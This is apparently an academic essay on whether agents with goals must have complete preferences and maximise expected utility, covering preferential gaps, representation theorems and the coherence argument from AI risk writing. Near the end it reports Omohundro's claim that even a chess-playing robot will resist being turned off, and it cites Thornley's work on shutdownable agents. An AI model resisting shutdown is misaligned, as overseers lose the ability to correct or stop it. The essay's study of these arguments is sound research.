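# Coherent goals without complete preferences: does an agent that wants things have to maximise expected utility?

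## From having goals to maximising expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires should fit together and how they bear on what the agent chooses. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents expected utility theory as the orthodox theory. Each outcome gets a number for how good it is, and the agent should prefer the option with the highest average, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In the Bayesian version, the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, which it revises as evidence comes in.

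Decision theorists rely on theorems to get from "this agent has goals" to "this agent maximises expected utility". One premise of these theorems is completeness, which means that the agent ranks every pair of options, including pairs it will never have to choose between.

### Wanting and preferring

Wanting is an attitude to one object, whereas preferring compares two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) likewise distinguishes comparative preference from one-place notions such as "is desired". Goals are naturally described as wants, but expected utility theory starts from preferences, so it matters how many preferences a want gives an agent.

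On a definition that goes back to 1919, a thing is good if it is better than its absence. If we define wanting in the same way, a woman who wants a garden prefers having one to not having one. Suppose she also wants a piano, and wants each whether or not she gets the other. There are four possible outcomes: both, the garden alone, the piano alone, and neither. Her wants rank "both" first and "neither" last, which settles five of the six pairwise comparisons, but not the one between the garden alone and the piano alone.

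The share of outcome pairs that an agent's wants leave unranked grows quickly with the number of wants. Ten independent wants give 1,024 possible outcomes and 523,776 pairs of outcomes. The wants rank one outcome above another only when it contains every wanted thing in the other and at least one more. This is true of 58,025 pairs, about 11 per cent.

A common scale of strength for desires might supply the rest. *Desires and Preferences*, a 2007 blog essay, treats each desire as having an absolute weight, so that a person should prefer X to Y exactly when the desire for X weighs more. This rules out circular preferences, because three numbers can't each exceed the next in a circle. It also rules out gaps, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. But giving every desire a weight on one scale already assumes completeness. Anyone who doubts that the woman must rank the garden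 against the piano will doubt, for the same reason, that her two desires have such weights.

The other option is to treat comparisons as basic. Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, argues that neither the form of rational choice theory nor computational efficiency can settle whether the states that move us to act are structured as preferences or as desires. He leans towards preferences because they make certain observed patterns in decision making easier to explain. Even if he is right, a mind built out of comparisons need not contain one for every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who is choosing among five objects and knows which one she likes best, so she doesn't need to rank the other four.

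### Indifference and preferential gaps

A ≽ B means that the agent regards A as at least as good as B, a relation called weak preference. For any pair, A ≽ B and B ≽ A can each be true or false, so there are four possible cases.

| | B ≽ A | not B ≽ A |
|---|---|---|
| **A ≽ B** | indifference (A ∼ B) | strict preference for A (A ≻ B) |
| **not A ≽ B** | strict preference for B (B ≻ A) | preferential gap (A ∥ B) |

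Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. It leaves the bottom right-hand cell empty.

From the outside, indifference and a gap can look the same, since an agent in either condition may take A today and B tomorrow. A small bonus separates them. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, observed that if a person is indifferent between two acts, then an arbitrarily small bonus attached to one of them should decide the matter. Let G be the garden, P the piano, and G+ the garden plus £10, with G+ ≻ G. If the woman is indifferent between G and P, she should strictly prefer G+ to P. If she has a gap, she can hold all of these at once:

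G+ ≻ G, G ∥ P, G+ ∥ P.

The extra £10 makes the garden better, but still not better than the piano. Savage was not fully satisfied with the test, because the tester already has to know what counts as a small bonus.

Savage's own system has no separate place for gaps, because he took "is not preferred to" as his basic relation. Nobody can prefer f to g and also g to f, so at least one of any two acts is not preferred to the other, and completeness is automatic. A gap instead violates transitivity, the axiom that rankings carry over along a chain, which Savage also assumed for "is not preferred to". G+ is not preferred to P, and P is not preferred to G, yet G+ is preferred to G. Allowing incomparable acts would do justice to the experience of indecision, he wrote, but he conjectured that it would prove a blind alley, losing much power and adding little realism. He also granted that "only an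 enthusiastic exploration could shed real light on the question".

Completeness is also trivial if preferring A just means being disposed to choose it and the agent has to choose something, because every pair of options is then ranked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers instead treat preference as a judgement that explains choices, which makes completeness a real restriction. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draws the same distinction and adds that a disposition to pick A over B arguably cannot distinguish strict preference from indifference. A richer behavioural account can look at choices over several related pairs, as Savage's bonus test does. An agent that reliably chooses in the pattern of G, G+ and P then shows a preference gap in its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it.

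### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences an expected utility function can represent. Their objects of preference are lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives it probability 1. Write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. The axioms apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

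- **Completeness.** A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- **Independence.** For any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves the order alone.
- **Continuity.** If A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great. For a lottery L that gives outcome Oₖ with probability pₖ,

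EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Everything else about u is fixed.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where utility numbers come from. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for sure and a lottery between the other two, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is ¾, then u(Bangkok) = ¼·0 + ¾·1 = ¾. If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be 4, which is still three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's utility to Cardiff's.

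In the proof, completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity gives every outcome in between a matching lottery over the best and the worst, which the agent likes just as much. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Independence ensures that replacing each prize in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery doesn't change the agent's ranking. If we also assume that only the final probabilities matter, and not the number of stages it takes to reach them, every lottery reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility. For example, Bangkok's matching lottery gives a ¾ chance of Cardiff, so a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam is equivalent to a ½ × ¾ = 37.5 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. The traveller must therefore prefer a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam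 otherwise, to the coin toss.

Her preferences might instead have a gap. She prefers Bangkok to any lottery with less than a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff, and prefers the lottery once the chance passes 90 per cent. Between those points she has no preference either way, but she is not indifferent. The theorem needs a single probability at which she is indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery, and she has only a range from 0.6 to 0.9 in which she prefers neither. Choosing a number from that range does not help. If u(Bangkok) is 0.75, for example, the utility function ranks Bangkok above a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of Cardiff, but she does not.

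More generally, the "only if" half of the theorem implies that a single preferential gap rules out representing an agent's preferences by expected utility. Expected utilities are real numbers, and of any two real numbers one is at least as great as the other. So an agent whose preferences match a ranking by expected utility ranks every pair of options and has no gaps.

Critics of expected utility have more often attacked independence. Maurice Allais gave the famous counterexample in 1953. In a version with a hundred numbered tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. The same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing otherwise. No utility function allows both preferences. If u($0) = 0, the first implies that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse.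 People with these preferences still rank all the lotteries on offer, but their ranking violates independence. An agent with gaps in its preferences fails a different condition of the theorem, completeness, because it leaves some options unranked.

An agent can satisfy the representation theorem without ever calculating an expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that the principle of maximising expected utility concerns which acts an agent chooses and leaves open how it chooses them. Habits and rules of thumb may be enough to produce those choices.

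### Savage's theorem and the Bayesian agent

The probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries are given, unlike those in most decisions. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather statistics, but she has to judge for herself how far they apply that day. Bayesian decision theory represents all her judgements of this kind with a single probability function, and Savage showed how to derive that function from her preferences.

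His options are acts, and an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Going for a stroll without an umbrella yields a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Taking the umbrella yields a comfortable stroll either way. The expected utility of an act f adds up, over the states s, the utility of what f yields in s times the agent's probability for s:

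U(f) = P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + …

If the very comfortable, comfortable and miserable strolls have utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the probability of rain is 20 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 and taking it has an expected utility of 0.7. Taking it has the higher expected utility when the probability of rain is above 30 per cent.

Savage inferred a person's probabilities from which events she would rather have a prize depend on. If she would rather win the prize if it rains than if a coin lands heads, she regards rain as more likely than heads. If she would rather bet on rain than on three heads in a row, but would rather bet on two heads in a row than on rain, she gives rain a probability between 1/8 and 1/4. Comparisons with longer runs of tosses narrow this range.

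Six axioms make this work for every event. P1 requires that the person's ranking of acts is complete and transitive. P2, which is closely related to independence, requires that states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to how she ranks those acts. Under P3, her ranking of outcomes does not vary with the state, and under P4, the event she would rather bet on does not vary with the prize. P5 rules out indifference to everything. P6 requires that she can divide the states finely enough, as with the coin tosses, to measure any event against small ones. If her preferences satisfy all six, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function fixed except for its zero and unit, that together yield her ranking of acts.

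A Bayesian agent then updates its probabilities on evidence. When it learns E, its new probability for a hypothesis H is the old probability of H and E divided by the old probability of E. Suppose dark clouds appear on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. Seeing them raises the probability of rain from 20 per cent to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16), or 50 per cent, and taking the umbrella becomes the better choice. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes this step, in which priors elicited from preferences are updated on objective evidence, as the basis of Bayesian computation.

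Completeness requires a Bayesian agent to rank any two outcomes by value and any two events by likelihood. In Savage's system both requirements follow from P1, because comparing the likelihood of two events means comparing two acts that offer the same prize, one on each event. A person could therefore rank all outcomes and still violate P1 because of her beliefs. Suppose she cares only about money but has no view on whether a nuclear war before 2100 is more or less likely than two heads in a row. Then she can't rank a bet that pays £100 if the war happens against one that pays £100 for two heads.

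P1 also covers many more acts than anyone could perform. Savage's theorem needs preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. It is hard to see what would be wrong with a person who had no opinion about where to rank that act. According to *On rereading Savage*, the statistician Dennis Lindley used to insist that critics of Bayesian probability point out which axiom they could not accept, and a critic could name P1.

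### The coherence argument

None of this explains why an agent should satisfy the axioms. One answer, influential in discussions of advanced AI, is that an agent that violates them will lose things it values. A dominated strategy is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A traveller follows one if she pays £600 for a seat she could have had for £500 and gets nothing for the extra money. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* defines a dominated strategy in terms of situations, as one for which some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation.

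With that definition the coherence argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If no expected utility function represents an agent's preferences, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents do not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So an expected utility function represents the preferences of any sufficiently capable agent.

People usually defend premise 2 by saying that a capable agent would notice its own mistakes. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the reasoning is that if people could spot a failure of coherence in a superintelligent agent, the agent could too, so we should expect powerful agents to appear coherent to us. Writers on AI risk often take the argument further. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs an argument that starts from whatever an agent happens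 to care about and concludes that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

Premise 1 is a strong claim because it covers every agent with even one gap in its preferences, however orderly they are otherwise. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a single gap rules out an expected utility representation. Evidence that agents with circular preferences lose money does not establish the premise, since the argument works only if gaps themselves lead to dominated strategies. The word "liable" is also ambiguous, as it could describe preferences that push an agent into a loss or preferences that merely permit one.

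### Requirement, prediction and design

People draw three different conclusions from the theorems and the coherence argument, and each needs its own defence.

Some conclude that rationality requires an agent to maximise expected utility. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's, the most compelling arguments for that principle. The argument is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, including completeness, so a utility function represents them; this function is the agent's true utility function, so a rational agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Many philosophers reject completeness as a requirement because they think rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not oblige it to have a judgement on everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision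 theorists ask only that it be possible to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences without violating the other requirements. Savage's own defence of his ordering axiom was partly personal. When he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable, much as he did on finding a contradiction in his beliefs. That discomfort supports ruling out cyclic preferences, but his only case for ruling out gaps was his conjecture that allowing them would lead up a blind alley.

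Others predict that capable artificial agents will come to maximise expected utility. Savage distinguished prediction from rational requirement. He thought his postulates were a crude and shallow theory of how people actually behave, useful mainly for policing his own decisions. Either can hold without the other, because people break requirements they accept, and training could fill the gaps in an AI system's preferences even if having those gaps were not irrational. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that coherence arguments do not imply that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms, but do suggest some pressure in that direction for systems that are already at least slightly goal-directed. The strength of that pressure is unknown, so the gaps could last a long time.

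The remaining conclusion is that engineers should build agents to fit the expected utility model. The model already informs much AI research, according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, but nobody can implement it in full. Without simplifying assumptions, an agent with credences and utilities over 50 logically independent propositions would need to store about 2.25 quadrillion numbers and revise them whenever it learned something. Designers therefore approximate, and an approximation can leave comparisons out. Even where a complete ranking is feasible, whether designers should want one depends on what the agent is for and how they plan to keep control of it. A proof that ideally rational agents have no gaps in their preferences would not settle this, because a designer may have good reasons to build an agent that is not ideally rational.

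## A Fabergé egg or a wedding album: can an agent want both and rank neither first?

A woman can take home either a Fabergé egg (a jewelled Easter egg from the workshop that supplied the Russian tsars) or her own wedding album, which she lost years ago. She wants both and doesn't prefer either to the other. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, she prefers that to the egg alone, but she still doesn't prefer either the egg with the dollar or the album to the other.

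Her attitudes follow the pattern of the garden and the piano. Philosophers use this pattern in the small-improvement argument to show that a person can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Below, E is the egg, E+ is the egg plus a dollar, and A is the album.

1. She prefers neither E nor A to the other.
2. She prefers E+ to E.
3. She prefers neither E+ nor A to the other.
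4. So she is not indifferent between E and A.

If she were indifferent between E and A, then E ≽ A and A ≽ E. Since E+ ≽ E and E ≽ A, transitivity gives E+ ≽ A. She does not strictly prefer E+ to A, so A ≽ E+ as well. But E ≽ A and A ≽ E+ give E ≽ E+, which contradicts step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the argument from a hint in Savage, through a version Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa, to Ronald de Sousa's discussion in 1974.

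No utility function can represent these attitudes if she prefers one option to another exactly when it has the higher utility. Two options she has no preference between must then have the same utility, since otherwise she would prefer the higher one. Suppose the album gets 100. Then the egg gets 100 by step 1, and the egg plus a dollar gets 100 by step 3, but by step 2 it must get more than the egg. Assigning 99 to the egg, 100 to the album and 101 to the egg plus a dollar would respect her one strict preference, but it would add two she doesn't have, for the album over the egg and for the egg plus a dollar over the album.

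Her attitudes to E, A and E+ might only show that a dollar is too small to register next to two things whose value is so hard to estimate, but this explanation can fail when a fourth option is added. It implies that she prefers one option to another only when its utility is higher by more than some margin. Utilities of 0 for E, 1 for A and 2 for E+, with a margin of 1.5, reproduce all three of her attitudes. Now let A+ be the album with a dollar added, and suppose she prefers A+ to A but still has no preference between A+ and E or between E+ and A. Her two strict preferences mean that u(E+) − u(E) and u(A+) − u(A) each exceed the margin, so they add up to more than twice the margin. The same total is [u(E+) − u(A)] + [u(A+) − u(E)], so at least one of these brackets also exceeds the margin, and she should prefer E+ to A or A+ to E. She has neither preference, so no margin fits all four options.

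Two utility functions can represent her attitudes, though a single one can't. One function ranks both versions of the egg above both versions of the album, the other does the reverse, and both rank each item higher with a dollar added. The rule that she prefers one option to another exactly when both functions rank it higher reproduces all her attitudes. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suggest interpreting such a set of utility functions as a person's lack of confidence in their own tastes, perhaps because they haven't had time to think them through.

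### Whether reason demands a ranking

Philosophers who use the small-improvement argument against completeness add that attitudes like the woman's need not be irrational. Doubts about completeness are older than the argument. *Consequences of comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2021), which defends completeness, begins by quoting its most distinguished doubters. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it very dubious that the axiom was an appropriate idealisation. Robert Aumann, in the 1962 paper that showed how much of utility theory survives without completeness, thought it perhaps the most questionable axiom of all. All the axioms misdescribe real people, but completeness was the only one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

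Aumann's contrast seems right for the woman with the egg. If a friend points out that some of her preferences run in a circle, she has a reason to give one up, as Savage felt he had. But not having ranked the egg against the album conflicts with none of her other attitudes. Any argument that she must rank them has to rest on something else, such as the losses that a gap in her preferences might bring.

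Some philosophers think she may be right not to rank them, given what the two things are worth. Joseph Raz compared a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and they don't seem equally good either, since slightly improving the legal career would not make it better than the musical one. Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably for such pairs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends keeping the words apart. Incommensurable things lack a common unit, as the side and diagonal of a square did for the Greeks, who could still see that the diagonal was longer. Incomparable things stand in no positive relation to each other, such as "better than" or "equally good".

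Ruth Chang accepts Raz's description of the careers but denies that they are incomparable. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997) she argues that nothing of value is incomparable with anything else, and she adds a fourth relation, parity, to the usual better, worse and equal. She holds that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, although neither was more creative and their fields are too different for them to have been equally creative. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If a small step along a single dimension can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then every sculptor in the line is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. One worry about this argument is that it resembles the faulty reasoning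 that nobody is bald because removing a single hair never makes someone bald.

Whether Raz or Chang is right makes little difference to expected utility theory. An agent that regards two options as on a par weakly prefers neither to the other, so it has a preferential gap. Facts about value also don't determine what anyone prefers. The woman could firmly prefer one of two things that are on a par, or have no preference between two things even though one is better.

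### The reply that she must choose something

A single choice between the egg and the album is weak evidence that the woman prefers the one she takes. She has to take one of them, and she would also have done so if she were indifferent or had tossed a coin. The fact that she will choose does count against the idea that gaps in an agent's preferences would leave it paralysed.

We learn more from repeated choices. If she always takes the album, whether the alternative is the egg or the egg plus a dollar, her behaviour fits the ranking A ≻ E+ ≻ E, and on a behavioural definition of preference she has no gap among the three. But having to choose doesn't guarantee that she will choose so consistently. She may take the egg on some occasions and the album on others.

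Dorr and colleagues offer a subtler definition for those who want to analyse preference in terms of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it is more disposed to choose X than Y, and is indifferent if it is equally disposed to choose either. If we can measure these dispositions by frequencies, this definition makes preferences complete, since the agent either chooses one option more often or chooses both equally often. But suppose the woman chooses the album over the egg half the time, chooses the album over the egg plus a dollar half the time, and always chooses the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone. She then counts as indifferent between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, although she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. Her preferences are complete but not transitive, so she still has no utility function.

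### Choosing at random or keeping what one has

A gap in an agent's preferences has to show up somehow in its behaviour, and theorists have modelled this in two ways. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, says that an agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them stochastically. In his example, the chocolate chips have not arrived on Monday, and he chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. On Tuesday he chooses at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he takes mint with chips over plain mint without hesitation. He uses "preference" as a technical term for such behaviour because he wants to design artificial agents that don't resist being shut down, and for that purpose only their behaviour matters.

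The economists Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler and the AI researcher John Wentworth have instead linked preference gaps to the status quo, so that an agent with no preference between two options keeps what it has. If the woman already holds the egg, she turns down the album, and if she holds the album, she turns down the egg, even with a dollar added. She would still trade the egg for the egg plus a dollar.

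Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo. When the egg and the album are both on the table and she owns neither, the rule of keeping what one has gives no prediction, whereas random choice applies to any pair. But people who lack a preference often take the nearer item, or the one they took last time, and a definition by random choice would count such a firm habit as a preference. The two definitions also predict different behaviour over a series of offers. A random chooser who holds E+ might swap it for the album and then the album for E, ending up a dollar poorer, while an agent that keeps what it has would never make the first swap.

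### Telling a gap from indifference

An experimenter could identify a gap with the same comparisons that ruled out a margin earlier, adding a dollar first to one side and then to the other. The experimenter offers each pair many times and records whether the agent reliably picks one option or switches between them.

| | E or A | E+ or E | E+ or A | A+ or E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent between E and A** | mixed | always E+ | always E+ | always A+ |
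| **Slight preference for A, worth under a dollar** | always A | always E+ | always E+ | always A+ |
| **Gap between E and A** | mixed | always E+ | mixed | mixed |

We can measure how wide the gap is by increasing the bonus. Ten dollars may make no difference to the woman, but a million probably would. Thornley would happily swap pistachio for mint with chips, but if the shop put raisins in the mint, he would reliably take the pistachio. He calls such gaps local. A global gap would remain no matter how much an option was improved or worsened.

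An agent that tends to keep what it has will keep whichever of the egg and the album it holds, rather than choosing sometimes one and sometimes the other. A simple dislike of trading could produce the same behaviour, so we have to rule it out. Suppose that the woman has a complete ranking but every swap takes her some effort. If the effort outweighs a dollar, she will refuse to trade the egg for an egg and a dollar. If it doesn't, she will either trade the egg for an album and a dollar, or trade the album for an egg and a dollar, or be willing to do both. So if she accepts the first trade and refuses the other two, a dislike of trading can't be the whole explanation, unless swapping between an egg and an album takes her more effort than swapping an egg for an egg and a dollar.

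A complete ranking that changes from day to day is harder to rule out. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) describes someone who picks a small, central flat one day and a large, distant one the next, and who would have paid an extra euro each day to get the one she picked. Her preferences are strict but unstable. If the woman with the egg strongly preferred eggs on some days and albums on others, her choices over a month could likewise produce every entry in the bottom row of the table.

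An experimenter can distinguish the two hypotheses by checking whether an agent's choices within a single day are consistent. An agent that has a complete ranking that day, and prefers E+ to E, will not choose A over E+ and then E over A. An agent that picks at random each time, with even odds, will do so on a quarter of days. Seeing the combination that often would be good evidence against a ranking that shifts only overnight, but not against one that shifts from minute to minute.

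### Is the answer indeterminate rather than missing?

John Broome thinks that supposed cases of incomparability are like borderline baldness, where it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. He compares the musical career with a range of possible legal careers, ordered from worst to best. The musical career is better than the worst legal career and worse than the best. For at least one legal career in between, it is not true that it is better than the musical career, nor that it is worse. If there is only one such legal career, it is equal to the musical career. If there are several, both claims may be neither true nor false of each, which Broome calls soft indeterminacy. Or both may be false of each, which he calls hard indeterminacy and which the small-improvement argument requires.

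Broome uses what he calls the collapsing principle to rule out a zone of hard indeterminacy with blurred edges. The principle says that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. If the zone's upper edge were blurred, there would be a legal career near it for which it is false that the standard career is better, and neither true nor false that the legal career is better. By the principle, the legal career would then simply be better, so the edge would not be blurred after all. A zone of hard indeterminacy would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, and "better than" is too vague for that.

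Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls the principle dubious, and Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject it although they share Broome's conclusion. They describe a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, at a moment when it is indeterminate whether the crown is yet part of the statue. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so by the principle the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The principle therefore implies the absurd conclusion that some but not all of the crown is part of the statue.

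Vagueness threatens the argument even without the principle. *The small improvement argument* (2008) says that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than", and Chang grants that, taken alone, it is consistent with vagueness. A critic can say that step 3 goes beyond the evidence, because it infers that the woman doesn't prefer E+ to A from the fact that it isn't definitely true that she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness explains the cases, we don't need incomparability as well.

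Chang replies that stipulation doesn't fully settle a hard comparison. Once we decide to count a man with thinning hair as bald, there is nothing more to find out, but if we decide to count law as the better of two careers, how they compare is still an open question. Dorr and colleagues doubt that this contrast is real. They imagine a sequence that alternates between legal and musical careers, with each kind improving along the way and each career hard to compare with the next. At every step, we are reluctant to say that one career is good and the one just before it is not. That reluctance is a symptom of vagueness if anything is, and it feels much like our reluctance to compare the careers.

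I think the better reply, for a theory of agents, doesn't depend on values. Suppose preference means reliable choice, and a woman picks the egg over the album 50 times out of 100, and the egg plus a dollar over the album just as often. Then she clearly lacks a preference in both cases, rather than being a borderline case of having one.

Her record is clear evidence of what she chooses, even if it is vague evidence of what eggs and albums are worth. The indeterminacy reading also does little to support the expected utility model, because if it is indeterminate whether she prefers E+ or A, it is equally indeterminate which utility function she is supposed to be maximising.

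### Is everything comparable?

Dorr and colleagues hold that every agent, rational or not, has complete preferences. They argue from the grammar of comparison. Their central principle, Comparability, is that for any adjective F, if it makes sense to ask how F each of two things is, then either one is more F than the other or they are equally F. The "if" clause excludes nonsensical questions, such as whether the number five is bluer than a song.

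*The case for comparability* supports the principle with inferences that almost everyone accepts. For example, if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. This inference would fail if the papers could be incomparable, because then neither would be as good as the other and neither would be better. A second argument relies on Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if x is good and y is not good, x is better than y. Someone who accepts this but thinks some careers are incomparable must say that a good career is never incomparable with one that falls just short of good. The same must then hold at the border of "very good" and at every similar border, which looks arbitrary.

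The argument moves from adjectives to agents by linking preferring to liking. A person prefers x to y if and only if she likes x more than y, and is indifferent if and only if she likes them equally. It sounds incoherent to say that a man prefers scuba diving to hang gliding although he likes hang gliding more, and the ordinary Finnish for "I prefer tea to coffee" literally means "I like tea more than coffee". Since liking more is a comparison, Comparability applies to it, so a person ranks any two things about which she has any preferences, if only as equal. On this view, the woman either prefers the egg, prefers the album or is indifferent between them, and doesn't know which. People go wrong by assuming that they can always tell what they prefer.

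The last point is a good one, because people sometimes discover a preference only when a coin toss goes against it. But the thesis also has a consequence that is hard to accept: since "more than" is transitive, the same link between preferring and liking more implies that nobody, however confused, has ever had cyclic preferences. Dorr and colleagues accept the parallel and advise anyone who finds it incredible to challenge that link rather than Comparability. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) challenges the case for Comparability itself by answering the arguments from Strong Monotonicity.

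Even if the thesis is true of the English word "prefer", decision theorists can define their own term, and Dorr and colleagues allow that newly coined comparatives may break their rules. They concede that their principles conflict with defining preference as a disposition to choose, or as a judgement that one thing is better. A person can judge that E+ is better than E while suspending judgement on how either compares with A. They reply that neither definition captures what we ordinarily mean. That may be so, but whether an agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser depends on its choices. A ranking that shows up in neither the woman's choices nor her reflection would not help anyone predict what she will take home.

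### Consistency without a full ranking

The woman's preferences have a good deal of structure. She never prefers a thing to itself, or prefers each of two things to the other. Her strict preferences are transitive: if she prefers E+ to E, and E to a chipped egg, she prefers E+ to the chipped egg. They are therefore acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point. Her weak preferences are transitive too. But the relation "is not preferred to" is not transitive for her. Savage assumed that it is transitive, a condition that Dorr and colleagues call negative transitivity and that gaps violate.

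Wanting several things does not guarantee even acyclicity. Thoma describes a person who cares about size, commute and closeness to nature, and compares three flats:

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat C** | small | medium | close |
| **Flat D** | medium | short | far |
| **Flat E** | large | long | medium distance |

She prefers D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings. Two of her three desires support each preference, but together the preferences form a cycle. If she had preferred one flat to another only when it was at least as good on all three counts and better on at least one, she would have left all three pairs unranked and avoided the cycle.

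Acyclic preferences are enough to guide a choice from any finite set of options. The agent can start with any option and keep switching to another in the set that it prefers. Because its preferences are acyclic, it never returns to an option it has left, so it must eventually reach one to which it prefers nothing else in the set. If the woman is choosing among E, E+ and A, she can rule out the plain egg. She can then take either the album or the egg with the dollar without violating any of her preferences.

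She could also adopt a completion, a complete ranking that keeps her strict preference for E+ over E and fills the gaps in her preferences. The album can go in five places: above E+, level with E+, between the two eggs, level with E, or below both. Thoma grants for the sake of argument that rationality requires precise preferences, but points out that neither expected utility theory nor a person's existing desires need determine which ones to adopt. The woman's desires for the egg, the album and an extra dollar are compatible with all five rankings.

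## The complete class theorem and the other results cited as coherence theorems

The woman's desires don't single out any one of those five rankings. The coherence argument would give her a reason to adopt one anyway, because its first premise implies that anyone with a gap in their preferences is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. Writers on AI have often presented that premise as an established theorem.

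### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

The claim seems to have started with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he credited von Neumann, Anscombe and Aumann with a theorem that an agent is "vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit" unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. Their theorems, however, start from axioms. Omohundro explained in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) that it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms, and much more persuasive to show that disobeying them leads to a loss. He therefore recast the theory in terms of "vulnerabilities", which use up an agent's time, space, matter or energy with no benefit.

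His main example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so wastes time driving in circles. He also mentioned sets of roulette bets that lose money whatever the outcome. He said that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. Evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that animals run into, whereas a self-improving system would look for its own before running into them. The paper behind the talks, Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), concludes that self-improving systems converge on the architecture von Neumann described. Omohundro (2008) built on it to argue that even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off unless its designers are very careful.

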